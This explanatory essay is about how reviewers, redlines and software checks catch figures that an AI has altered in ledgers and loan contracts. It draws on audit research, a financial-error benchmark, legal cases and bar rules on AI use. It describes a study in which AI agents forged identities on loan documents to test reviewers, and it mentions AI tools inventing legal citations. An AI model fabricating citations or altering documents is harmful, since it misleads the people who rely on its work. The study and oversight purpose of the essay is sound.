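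A manager can also satisfy the rule on paper by seeing a colleague's initials on the ledger and adding their own without checking any figures. Hospitals that require two nurses to sign for a medicine have the same problem. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to go through the whole process for a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An accountant who has approved the same supplier's invoices for years might reason the same way.

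In the strictest kind of double check, two people work without seeing each other's results. For the purchases ledger, a second clerk would type the amounts from the invoices without looking at the ledger, so the $42,800 recorded there couldn't influence what the clerk typed. A program would then compare the two lists.

If an AI edits the ledger and one accountant approves it, only one person has checked the figures. A firm that counts the AI as the first reviewer is missing one of the two human checks that four-eyes review requires.

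### What a reviewer of accounts does

A reviewer usually begins by checking whether the figures are believable. An invoice for $4.8 million would stand out in the company's ledger, but one for $42,800 wouldn't, and neither would a debt limit of 3.5 in the loan agreement. The reviewer may also recalculate totals, which reveals Change A but not Change B or Change C. Tracing each figure to its source, such as the supplier's invoice or the terms agreed with the lender, can reveal all three changes, but it is the slowest method, so reviewers often trace only some of the figures.

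Reading for sense is a weak check on its own. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls it "eyeballing" and finds no evidence that it substantially reduces errors in spreadsheets, or that it at least catches the most serious ones, as is commonly believed. Panko recommends inspecting every formula instead, as programmers do with lines of code.

Such an inspection has to be slow to work. In one software study that Panko cites, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, but in only 0.6% when they read 200. Comparing an amount with an invoice is easier than checking a line of code, but even at 200 entries an hour, a reviewer would need 50 hours for the company's ledger. That is 25 sessions at the two-hour limit software inspectors commonly use to stay alert.

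Haste may also affect the documents that auditors check most carefully. Published audit reports go through a rigorous review, but *Audit Engagement Review* found mistakes in them more often when the auditors had worked under time pressure.

### How many errors one reviewer finds

Researchers measure recall by planting errors in a document and counting how many of them reviewers find. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) reports an average recall of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total.

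That average includes errors that differ widely in how hard they are to find. In one of the experiments, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% found even the simplest ones, fewer than 40% found half of the errors, and fewer than 10% found the three hardest. Nobody found all 14. In another experiment, from 1993, people found 56% of the errors on average. Certified public accountants did slightly better than business students, but spreadsheet experience made no difference to how many errors people found.

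Most of these were errors in building a spreadsheet, such as a wrong formula or a missing cost, so the rates may not apply to altered amounts. Proofreading is arguably closer to spotting two swapped digits. By Panko's figures, proofreaders find 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. But an amount such as $42,800 doesn't look wrong on the page the way a misspelt word usually does.

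In auditing, too, a junior auditor records each test in working papers, and a more senior one checks them for mistakes. In *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) report that reviewers in earlier experiments rarely found more than 50% of the planted errors, even in highly simplified cases. Reviewers found 75% in a study where they specialised in the client's industry and the errors were common in that industry.

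Reviewers also overestimate how well they do. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, found that both junior and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgements about errors. Under a four-eyes rule, an overconfident first reviewer gives the second a reason to check less carefully.

Audit researchers call an error mechanical if someone has miscalculated a figure or copied it wrongly, and conceptual if someone has misapplied a test or misread its result. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found that senior auditors identified conceptual errors more accurately than junior staff, but junior staff did better on mechanical ones. Change A is a mechanical error, so the partner who signs off the audit may be the wrong person to look for it.

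### FinED-Bench

People can also miss errors that contradict something else in the same document. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, a benchmark of 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. The documents include research reports, contracts and prospectuses, all published after February 2025 so that the models tested were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o generated the errors, and five financial experts checked them.

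The errors fall into three groups. General knowledge errors include impossible dates, such as 30 February, and missing numbers. Financial knowledge errors include misused terms and wrong units. Financial reasoning errors are contradictions and miscalculations, such as when a document gives a tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another.

Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of the documents. The table compares their average results with those of GPT-4o, the best model in the main test, and Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model.

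| Reviewer and measure | General knowledge errors | Financial knowledge errors | Financial reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: recall | 60.6% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Students: share of flags that were right | 83.3% | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o: recall | 78.8% | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o: share of flags that were right | 39.2% | 43.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B: recall | 49.8% | 33.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-14B: share of flags that were right | 53.2% | 53.6% | 40.7% |

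The students missed more than half of the contradictions and miscalculations, but most of the errors they flagged were real. GPT-4o found more errors but also raised far more false alarms. It once flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter 2025 report.

Two second-year students don't represent professional reviewers well. Their recall may also understate how many errors they noticed, because the strict scoring counted a flag only if it identified the right sentence and the right type of error. The model scores are old, since He et al. ran the GPT models in May 2025. On a later set of 56 English documents, GPT-5 found 50% of the errors and 57% of its flags were correct, but newer models have since replaced it.

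The test was easier in one respect, because the experts deleted any planted error that a reader couldn't infer from the rest of the document. The students' 44% applies only to the errors that remained. The benchmark would have excluded a loan agreement whose only mention of the debt limit was a false 3.5, as well as a ledger after Change B.

### Loan reviewers and AI-edited statements

The most direct evidence on documents altered by AI comes from Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*. They started with 47 genuine files belonging to one person, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. AI agents with a special editing tool then replaced that person's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants. The agents kept the original fonts and layout and left every amount, date and balance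 unchanged. Some edits failed, so the three packages contained 134 altered files rather than 141.

Each package went to one of three freelance reviewers who had worked as underwriters (who assess loan applications) or loan processors (who prepare them). Ren and colleagues told the reviewers that the work was for research but not that the files had been altered. They asked them to follow their usual procedure, report any problems, including doubts about authenticity, and give a verdict and a reason for each file.

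One reviewer skipped two files, which left 132 judgements. The reviewers marked 115 files as clear and 15 as suspicious, and said they had too little information on the other two. Ren and colleagues compared the reviewers' reasons for the 17 files not marked clear with the original documents. In 14 judgements, or 10.6% of the total, the reviewer had named something that the editing had changed. In the other three, the reviewer had suspected a genuine feature, such as an account with a balance of zero.

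The editing had left some contradictions in the documents. For example, an account number might end in different digits in two parts of the same statement, or a taxpayer number might differ between two forms for the same applicant. Ren and colleagues knew about these contradictions and kept them. Reviewers' results depended heavily on where the contradiction was.

| Contradiction in identifying numbers | Judgements | Named a real alteration |
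|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 (0%) |

All 14 successes came from mismatched numbers, not the look of the page. Some reviewers wrote that savings statements looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements looked the same.

The table's three rows roughly match Changes A, B and C, but the percentages shouldn't be used as recall rates for those changes because the agents changed identities, not amounts. A false amount can break a total, which gives a reviewer another way to find it. Also, most of the files without a contradiction were credit-card statements, so document type may partly explain the zero.

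The study is small, and its rates are not estimates for the profession. Each reviewer saw a different package, so the effect of a careless reviewer can't be distinguished from that of a difficult package. The same false number often appeared in several files, so the 132 judgements aren't independent. Because every file was forged, the study can't measure a false alarm rate. One reviewer also corrected 18 verdicts from suspicious to clear after reporting a labelling mistake.

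The working conditions probably lowered the result. Reviewers received $25 or $30 for up to 47 files, roughly 50 to 70 cents a file, and couldn't call the bank. A lender would normally do more before approving a loan. Ren and colleagues are also linked to Scam.ai, which develops tools for detecting forged documents and benefits if people believe that human reviewers miss forgeries. However, they are candid about the study's limits and don't claim that any product would have done better.

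### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses 40% of errors, a second seems an obvious remedy. Let *r* be the first reviewer's recall and *q* the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one finds. Together they find

*R* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*

Suppose each reviewer finds 60% of errors when working alone. If their misses are independent, the second finds 60% of what the first missed, and the two together find 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. If the second finds only a quarter of what the first missed, the two together find 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. Out of 100 altered figures, 30 would then get past both reviewers instead of 16.

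Real reviewers don't miss errors independently of one another. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If individuals' misses were independent, groups of three would have found about 95%, so the groups missed more than three times as many errors as they would have under independence.

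Two reviewers can find fewer errors together than their individual rates suggest, even when neither influences the other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer finds 30%, so each finds 60% overall. Together they find 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones. That is 75% overall, rather than the 84% they would find if every error were equally hard, because the second reviewer mostly finds easy errors that the first already found.

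Adding reviewers does not help when none of them has the information that would reveal the error. Lawyers who read a new loan agreement without the old one or the agreed terms cannot know that a figure of 3.5 should be 3.0.

A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's tick beside $42,800 may expect the figure to be right and look less closely. Two reviewers of the same AI draft may also share automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

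Some people make less effort when they know that someone else is checking too, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this in two experiments in which participants monitored an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. In experiments of this kind, people with a partner checked the system less often than people working alone. In one of them, two partners together made no more checks than one person working alone. Participants' effort dropped less if they expected feedback on their own performance.

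### The Citibank payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It instead sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, even though three people had approved the payment. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting case in New York, explained in his findings how this happened.

To pay the interest, staff entered the transaction in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They planned to send the principal, the amount Revlon had borrowed, to an internal account so that only the interest would leave the bank. This required changing three fields on the screen, but they changed only one. Under the bank's six-eyes rule for such payments, one person entered the transaction, a second checked it and a third approved it. All three people believed that changing one field was enough,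 contrary to the bank's manual. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show how much, and the staff expected the interest to leave.

If the three reviewers had each had an independent 60% chance of noticing the error, all of them would have missed it only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But they shared the same mistaken idea of what the screen should look like, and the screen matched it. A fourth reviewer with that idea would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who compared the total leaving the bank with the interest due could have found the error without understanding the software.

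Some of the lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. According to *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), the lenders who kept it testified that they had thought Revlon was repaying its loan early. Each had received exactly what Revlon owed it. Furman ruled for the lenders, reasoning that it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect such a sophisticated bank of such a large mistake. An appeals court disagreed in September 2022, holding that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have made inquiries. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

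### Which kinds of review help most

Despite these failures, reviewing does reduce errors. Panko's groups found 83% of the planted errors, while individuals found 63%. According to Panko's recommendations for spreadsheet testing, several rounds of testing in the software industry cut the share of faulty lines from 2–5% to 0.1–0.3%. Gold and colleagues cite research showing that auditors do better work when they know someone will review it. That benefit probably doesn't extend to an AI that miscopies a figure by accident.

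The medical evidence is less encouraging. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with a double check and 2.98 with a single check. The error rate was 29% lower with the double check, but the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

The effect is probably modest because most double checks aren't independent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, reports that the nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the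 second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review advises the second nurse to compare the dose directly with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check.

An accountant can do the same by starting from the supplier's invoice instead of the ledger, the AI's summary or a colleague's ticks. A stricter check is to retype the amounts without seeing the ledger. Suppose a clerk retypes all 10,000 invoices and gets 1% of them wrong, which is at the low end of the error rates that Panko gives for simple mental tasks. A program comparing the two lists would then find the altered steel invoice along with about 100 of the clerk's own mistakes. For each difference, the accountant would only have to check which of the two amounts was on the invoice. Change A or Change B would go unnoticed only if the clerk made the same mistake as the AI on the same invoice.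 Retyping 10,000 invoices is expensive, though, so a company might do it only for large payments or for entries that an AI has edited.

Choosing reviewers with different strengths also helps. In Harding and Trotman's study, combined results from a junior and a senior auditor were better than those from two juniors or two seniors. Both people should review the whole ledger, rather than leaving mechanical errors to the junior and conceptual ones to the senior. Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, tested specialisation with 35 managers and 39 seniors, and those with a specialised task were significantly less accurate than those who looked for everything. Bamber and Ramsay (2001) report in *Research Summary 13* that they were also slower.

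The two reviewers don't need to meet. Panko's groups found no new errors together and only pooled what their members had already found alone. One group lost an error that a member had found earlier. Combining two written lists would have worked as well and would have kept the second reviewer from seeing the first one's conclusions too soon.

Preparing accounts may make people better at checking them. *The effect of off-site audit work on the judgment quality* found that junior auditors who had first prepared basic audit work identified more planted mechanical errors than those who only reviewed it. If AI takes over that preparation, reviewers may have less experience of doing the work they check.

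A reviewer who finds an error also has to report it. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors what they would do if they found an error after the formal review ended. For mechanical errors, auditors were more willing to report their own than a colleague's, and more willing in an office that treated mistakes as normal than in one that assigned blame. The experiment didn't include errors made by an AI. An accountant might report those more readily, since no colleague made them, but reporting them would still make the colleague who approved the AI's work look careless.

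An independent check of the loan agreement takes only a few minutes. A second lawyer can write down the debt limit from the terms both sides agreed to before opening the new draft. The lawyer will then see that the limit in the draft is 3.5 instead of the agreed 3.0.

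## Contracts: comparing versions when figures have no total to agree with

A lawyer who writes down the agreed debt limit before opening the draft will find Change C, but only if the limit is one of the figures the lawyer thinks to write down. A long loan agreement also contains interest rates, fees, notice periods and repayment dates. Many of them appear only once, and no sum in the document depends on them. (Some agreements repeat the debt limit in a form that the borrower fills in to report its debts. The two figures would then disagree if the AI changed only one of them.)

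Lawyers therefore have to compare the draft with something else, either an earlier version or a record of what the two sides agreed.

### Term sheets, defined terms and sign-off

A term sheet is a short list, sometimes just an email, of the main terms that the two sides settle before the lawyers start drafting. It is the best record for finding Change C because it gives the limit and both sides have a copy that the AI can't edit. But it may not mention smaller terms, such as the 30 days the company has to put right a missed payment, in which case it wouldn't help a lawyer notice that the AI had changed 30 days to 60.

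Lawyers also check that a contract's definitions and cross-references are consistent. A loan agreement defines a term such as "Total Debt" once and then uses it throughout. Software can list capitalised terms that have no definition and references to clauses that don't exist. This check is worth running because an AI that rewrites an agreement can easily introduce these errors, but it would not detect Change C. It would also miss a new definition of Total Debt that left out the company's leases, even though that change would let the company borrow more with the limit still at 3.0.

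Before the clients sign, the lawyers on both sides confirm that they accept the final version. This is a form of four-eyes review in which the reviewers have opposing interests. Only the lender's lawyer has a good reason to look for a limit that has gone up, and each lawyer may assume that the other has read the clause.

### How a redline works

A redline is a comparison that marks every difference between two versions of a document. To make one, a program splits both versions into words and looks for the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in each. It leaves those words unmarked, strikes through the rest of the old version and underlines the rest of the new one.

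Suppose the old clause reads "The Borrower shall ensure that Total Debt does not exceed 3.0 times EBITDA." If the AI changes only 3.0 to 3.5, 12 of the 13 words match, so the redline shows just 3.0 struck through and 3.5 underlined, which a reader can hardly miss.

The program can leave a word unmarked only if both versions contain it in the same place in that series, so a redline of the full text shows every changed figure, however small the change and whoever made it. The redline misses changes in any parts the program skips, such as a scanned schedule it treats as a picture, or tables and footnotes if someone has set it to ignore them.

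The result also depends on the baseline, the older version in the comparison. If the AI raised the limit in the fifth draft, a redline of the sixth draft against the fifth doesn't show the change, because both contain 3.5, but a redline against the fourth does. The safest baseline is the last version that a person checked against the agreed terms, saved where the AI can't edit it. A lawyer should also make the redline personally, since one from the other side may use the wrong baseline or leave something out.

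### When the baseline is already wrong

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC v. ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund* (2013) concerns an error that lawyers copied from one contract to the next. ASB, which invested for pension funds, put up about 99% of the money for several student housing projects that Scion managed. In May 2007 they agreed by email that Scion would receive 20% of the profits above a certain return and 35% above a higher one.

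A junior lawyer at ASB's law firm drafted the first contract on these terms and put two paragraphs in the wrong order, so Scion would receive its 20% share before the investors had recovered their capital. All the percentages were correct, so checking only the figures against the email would not have revealed the error.

The lawyer then copied this contract to make the next one. In the profit-sharing clause, the lawyer only replaced "First" with "8%" in two places and "Second" with "12%" in one. A redline against the earlier contract would have shown these three harmless changes but not the error. ASB's investment committee approved the deal based on an internal memorandum that wrongly said the clause was consistent with the agreed terms. An AI's summary of a contract could mislead a committee in the same way.

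The error surfaced in 2010, when Scion asked ASB to buy out its share of a project that had lost about a quarter of its value. Scion had invested $479,000 and wanted $1.83 million. Without the error, the price would have been about $348,000. An ASB manager who hadn't worked on the original deal replied in less than half an hour that it seemed odd for a loss-making project to pay a bonus. The problem was noticed once the clause had been turned into a dollar amount, and a lawyer can do the same calculation with sample figures before signing.

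### Tracked changes and reworded documents

Many lawyers rely on tracked changes, the word processor's own record of edits. Unlike a redline, this record shows who made each edit and when. But it contains only edits made while tracking was on, and the mark for a change disappears once someone accepts it. If an AI tool reads the agreement and writes a new file, that file may have no tracked changes and so look unedited. A fresh comparison avoids these problems because it uses only the text of the two versions.

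A fresh comparison is harder to check when the AI has reworded the whole agreement. Suppose the AI modernises the debt clause to "The Borrower must keep Total Debt at or below 3.5 times EBITDA." The redline strikes through seven words and underlines six, and the old and new figures are among those 13 marked words. Apart from the figure, the new sentence means the same as the old one, so a reader checking the style may approve it.

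The redline of a 100-page agreement with 30 such changes per page would contain 3,000 changes. At five seconds each, a lawyer would need more than four hours to read them all. The redline would still show the new limit, but the lawyer would have to notice it among changes that are almost all harmless.

A lawyer can make the change easier to find by keeping rewording and negotiated changes in separate versions. If a version changes only the wording, every figure should stay the same, so the lawyer can check the redline for figures alone. A program can also extract the figures from both versions and compare them. It would flag 3.5, along with some harmless differences such as "thirty days" becoming "30 days". Comparing figures wouldn't catch a changed definition, or "at most" becoming "at least", so someone still has to read the wording. Targeted edits avoid most of these problems because they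 leave the other clauses unchanged and produce a short redline.

### The General Motors loan filing

Two disputes over documents written before AI drafting show how lawyers can approve a wrong number even when several firms have it in front of them. The first involved a wrong file reference and is described in *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2015), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

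JPMorgan acted as the lenders' agent in two unrelated General Motors (GM) financings, a property deal of about $300 million from 2001 and a loan of about $1.5 billion from 2006. For each, JPMorgan had filed public notices, called financing statements, that recorded the lenders' claim on certain GM assets. Such a claim matters most in a bankruptcy, because it lets a lender collect from those assets ahead of creditors without one.

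In September 2008 GM decided to repay the smaller financing and asked its law firm, Mayer Brown, to prepare the documents. A partner gave the work to an associate, who asked a paralegal to search for financing statements against GM in Delaware. The paralegal, who didn't know the deal or the purpose of the search, found three statements, numbered 2092532 5, 2092526 7 and 6416808 4. The first two belonged to the smaller financing, but the third belonged to the $1.5 billion loan and covered equipment and fixtures at 42 GM sites.

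The associate put all three on a checklist of claims to cancel, and Mayer Brown drafted a cancellation for each. It sent copies to GM, JPMorgan and JPMorgan's lawyers at Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. The JPMorgan managing director who received them had signed the documents for the larger loan. A Simpson Thacher lawyer replied, "Nice job on the documents", and asked only that the words "for the Investors" be removed after the bank's name. The same lawyer later approved and signed an agreement that listed the three file numbers again. After GM repaid the smaller financing on 30 October, all three cancellations went on the public record.

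People at four organisations had a chance to see the wrong number, and nobody noticed it. The checklist, the draft cancellations and the later agreement matched each other because they all came from the same search. In that respect the error resembles Change B. A redline would not have helped, because these were new documents with no correct earlier version. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to look up file 6416808 4 or compare the checklist with JPMorgan's own records of the smaller financing.

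After GM went bankrupt in 2009, JPMorgan told the committee representing the unsecured creditors about the error. The committee argued that the cancellation was valid and that the lenders had therefore lost their claim. JPMorgan replied that it had never meant to cancel anything connected with the larger loan. A bankruptcy judge agreed with the bank, but the Second Circuit reversed the decision in 2015 because JPMorgan had reviewed the document and authorised its filing, which was enough under Delaware law, whatever the bank had intended. The Delaware Supreme Court, which the federal judges had consulted, reasoned that parties who could escape their mistaken filings "would have little incentive to ensure the accuracy" of them.

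The lenders eventually agreed to pay $231 million, about 15% of the loan, to settle the dispute (Hals, 2019, *Long fight over error in JPMorgan loan to GM settles for $231 mln*). They had other financing statements that the mistake hadn't affected, which probably limited the loss. Some of the lenders had learned of the error only years after JPMorgan did. They also sued Mayer Brown, GM's law firm, but a court dismissed the case because the firm owed them no duty (Justia, 2017, *Oakland Police & Fire Retirement System v. Mayer Brown, LLP*).

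### The $92,885 ship mortgage

In the second dispute, the same set of papers contained a correct copy of the figure. The insurer Prudential had lent money to a shipping company, United States Lines, secured by a mortgage on the company's ships. By 1986 the company still owed $92,885,000 and was struggling to pay, so its main creditors agreed to new terms. One of the documents, an amendment to the mortgage, should have recorded the new balance but gave it as $92,885.

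The law firm Haight, Gardner, Poor & Havens had typed the amendment on a word processor. It represented another creditor, General Electric's finance company, while Dewey Ballantine represented Prudential and Gilmartin, Poster & Shafto represented United States Lines. None of the parties or their lawyers noticed the error before the deal closed on 14 April 1986, according to the New York Appellate Division's decision in *Prudential Ins. Co. of America v. Dewey Ballantine, Bushby, Palmer & Wood* (1991). The next day the amendment was recorded with the Coast Guard, which kept the register of ship mortgages.

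The Second Circuit's *The Prudential Insurance Company of America v. S.S. American Lancer* (1989) describes two other clues in the papers. A copy of the new loan terms attached to the amendment gave the correct balance on its first page. The amendment also replaced section 33 of the mortgage when it should have replaced section 31, which stated the old balance of about $126.9 million, so the mortgage then contained two wrong balances.

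Any of several checks could have caught this. Comparing the amendment with its attachment would have revealed the missing zeros. A program that looks for references to missing clauses would have found nothing, because section 33 existed, but a lawyer who opened that section would have seen that the amendment replaced the wrong text. Reading for sense should also have been enough, since eight cargo ships are far too much security for a debt of $92,885. The lawyers probably skimmed the amendment as a formality. Change C would be much harder to find, because the false limit is believable and the agreement does not repeat it elsewhere.

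The error surfaced after United States Lines filed for bankruptcy in November 1986. The company and its other creditors argued that Prudential had first claim on the ships for only $92,885. Before the courts ruled on this, Prudential settled with United States Lines by giving up 17.5% of the net proceeds from selling the ships. The New York Court of Appeals' *Prudential Ins. v. Dewey, Ballantine, Bushby, Palmer & Wood* (1992) lists this among Prudential's losses, at $11.4 million for five of the ships, before legal costs.

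General Electric's finance company continued to litigate and lost. It admitted that it had always known the true amount and that the figure was a typing error. The Second Circuit saw no reason to give it a windfall of about $92 million and upheld the mortgage for the full sum.

Prudential had also received a formal letter from Gilmartin assuring it that the mortgage documents were "legal, valid and binding". The New York Court of Appeals held that a law firm can owe a duty to someone other than its client when it sends such a letter, but that this letter hadn't caused the loss. A lender that receives such general assurances still needs someone to check the figures.

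### Correcting a contract afterwards

A court can correct a written contract that doesn't match what the parties agreed. American lawyers call this reformation, and the usual ground is a shared mistake. Suppose the company and its lender agreed on 3.0 and both signed the version with 3.5 without noticing. A court could change the limit back to 3.0 if the lender proved what they had agreed. The proof has to be strong, and courts in Delaware and Michigan require "clear and convincing" evidence. An email that gives the limit as 3.0 would be very useful. The lender would have a harder case with only a banker's memory of the negotiations.

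A court may also correct the text if only one side was mistaken and the other knew. In the student housing case, one of Scion's founders noticed the misplaced paragraph, understood that it favoured the company, and kept quiet. Scion argued that silence alone didn't justify a correction, but the *Scion Breckenridge* court disagreed and upheld the correction of all three contracts. ASB's president hadn't read the contracts carefully, but the court didn't hold that against ASB because he had acted in good faith and relied on his staff and lawyers. The court would not, however, accept failure to read a contract as a reason to cancel it. A lender in Delaware that overlooked Change C could therefore ask for the right limit, but it couldn't use its failure to read the contract to get out of the loan.

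Deliberate changes are the clearest case. In *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (Sixth Circuit, 1985), an employer dismissed a lawyer and offered him $38,000 to give up all claims against it. He retyped the release on the same model of typewriter, with the same headings and paragraphs, and added an exception for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. The employer's representative signed it without noticing. When the lawyer later sued for age discrimination, the court found that he had committed fraud and restored the original wording. His change was an integrity attack that a redline against the original would have revealed.

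The U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 216. Reformation* notes that the victim of such a fraud may have the contract cancelled instead. None of this would have saved JPMorgan's cancelled claim, because the financing statement was a public notice, not an agreement between two parties, and the only legal question was whether the bank had authorised the filing.

Even a successful correction can take years. ASB and Scion signed the first faulty contract in 2007, and the Delaware Supreme Court decided the case in 2013. If the company in the example breached the true debt limit in the meantime, the lender might regain its bargaining power only after the money was gone.

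### What a lawyer should do about a mistake

Suppose the company's lawyer notices the 3.5 shortly before the signing. The limit favours the company, and the lender's lawyer hasn't mentioned it. A 1986 informal opinion from the American Bar Association (ABA) considered a similar case, in which one lawyer had accidentally left an agreed provision out of the final contract. According to a summary from the Maryland Courts, the opinion advises the lawyer on the side that gains to contact the lawyer who drafted the contract and correct the error. The lawyer doesn't need to consult the client first, because the parties have already made their agreement and the client has no decision left to make.

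The State Bar of New Mexico applied this opinion to a wrong figure. A company had offered $1,400 to settle a claim and then sent a cheque for $14,000. Although the claimant's lawyer had been asking for $10,000, the bar's committee advised the lawyer to point out the apparent error.

Not every professional body agrees. In one case, a client wanted to keep quiet about an omission that neither the client nor the lawyer had caused. The Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethics Hotline & Opinions* advised that, because neither had caused it, the rule on truthfulness didn't require the lawyer to reveal it, so the duty of confidentiality to the client applied.

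The duty is stronger when the change came from the lawyer's own side, as it would if the company's AI had made it. Ezel's *State Bar of California COPRAC Formal Opinion 2013-189* reproduces an opinion on a hypothetical sale for $5 million, with $2 million of the price allocated to the seller's promise not to compete. The seller's lawyer cuts that allocation to $1, which makes the promise worthless because the buyer's only remedy for a breach is to get the allocated amount back. The lawyer makes the change deliberately, but the redline sent to the buyer's lawyer accidentally omits it.

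The California committee found nothing unethical in the lawyer's conduct up to that point. But staying silent after discovering the defect might amount to deceit or fraud, depending on the circumstances. If the client forbids disclosure, the lawyer may have to withdraw. In a second version, the seller's lawyer only passes on a concern about tax, and the buyer's lawyer makes the damaging change, apparently in response. The committee found that the seller's lawyer had done nothing to induce this error and so had no duty to disclose it. The opinion is only advisory, predates California's current rules, and doesn't cover mistakes in writing down terms the parties have already agreed. If the AI made Change C by accident, it is that kind of mistake, so the ABA's advice fits it better.

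The Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* also says that a lawyer who had narrowed the other side's draft release should have told them about the changes. A company's lawyer who sends back an agreement that an AI has reworded would do well to attach a full redline, even if the lawyer believes only the style has changed.

### Rules for lawyers who use AI

Professional bodies in the United States spent much of 2026 writing rules on AI. The main principle is the same as in England, where solicitors answer for their work however they prepared it. The New York State Bar Association's governing body approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. They include a separate guideline on diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work. The association says one aim is to ensure that "legal decisions are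 in human hands" (quoted in Katz, 2026, *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*).

The Florida Bar has gone further in a proposed opinion on AI agents. According to Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, agents should never take depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before a trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Copying a debt limit into a new draft doesn't call for that judgement, although deciding what limit a client should accept does. An accident like Change C would therefore probably fall under the ordinary duty to check one's work.

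These rules still differ from state to state. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reports on a bill that would make California one of the first states to regulate this use explicitly. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar committee wants a national framework in the ABA's model rules, on which states base their own.

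### False citations as evidence about sign-off

The New York courts published an AI guide for lawyers in October 2026. Lawyers don't have to disclose that they used AI, but they must verify every citation and keep a record that they did, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). The emphasis on citations follows several years in which lawyers filed documents citing cases that an AI had invented.

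The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline in federal court in Manhattan. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without looking up the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers couldn't find several of them. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

A lawyer's signature on a brief is supposed to mean that someone has made reasonable inquiries into its contents. In *Mata*, one lawyer signed because he trusted another, who had trusted the AI. Looking up the cases would have taken minutes, and the lawyers knew that an opponent and a judge would read the brief. If lawyers skip a check this easy when they are this likely to be caught, some will surely also skip comparing a contract with its term sheet. These cases don't show how often lawyers skip such checks, because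 they include only the lawyers who got caught and not the many who check their work.

A false citation is much easier to check than a changed figure, because anyone with access to a legal database can search for the case. The opposing side also gains by exposing it. By contrast, the true debt limit is in private emails and earlier drafts that only the parties and their advisers have, and the side that gains from the error may prefer to say nothing. After signing, the agreement may go unread until the company gets into difficulty.

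Some false citations are closer to Change C. If an AI cites a real case but misstates what the court decided, a search finds the case and the citation looks correct. To catch the error, the lawyer has to read the relevant passage of the decision, just as a lawyer checking the debt limit has to read the figure in the term sheet.

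## Checks by software: seals, formulas and a second AI

Three kinds of software check could find a figure that an AI has changed. A program runs its comparison every time, even when a lawyer in a hurry might skip it. A seal is a short code calculated from a record, and it stops matching if the record changes. A formula uses a fixed rule to recalculate an answer, such as whether a company has breached its loan limit. A second AI reads the first one's work and reports anything that looks wrong.

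### Check digits and control totals

A check digit is an extra digit that a program calculates from the rest of a number. Banks and publishers use them to catch typing errors in account numbers and book numbers. One common method multiplies each digit by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the check digit that brings the sum to a multiple of 11. Companies rarely put check digits on amounts, but the steel invoice makes a convenient example. With weights of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the amount of $48,200 gives

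(4 × 6) + (8 × 5) + (2 × 4) + (0 × 3) + (0 × 2) = 72

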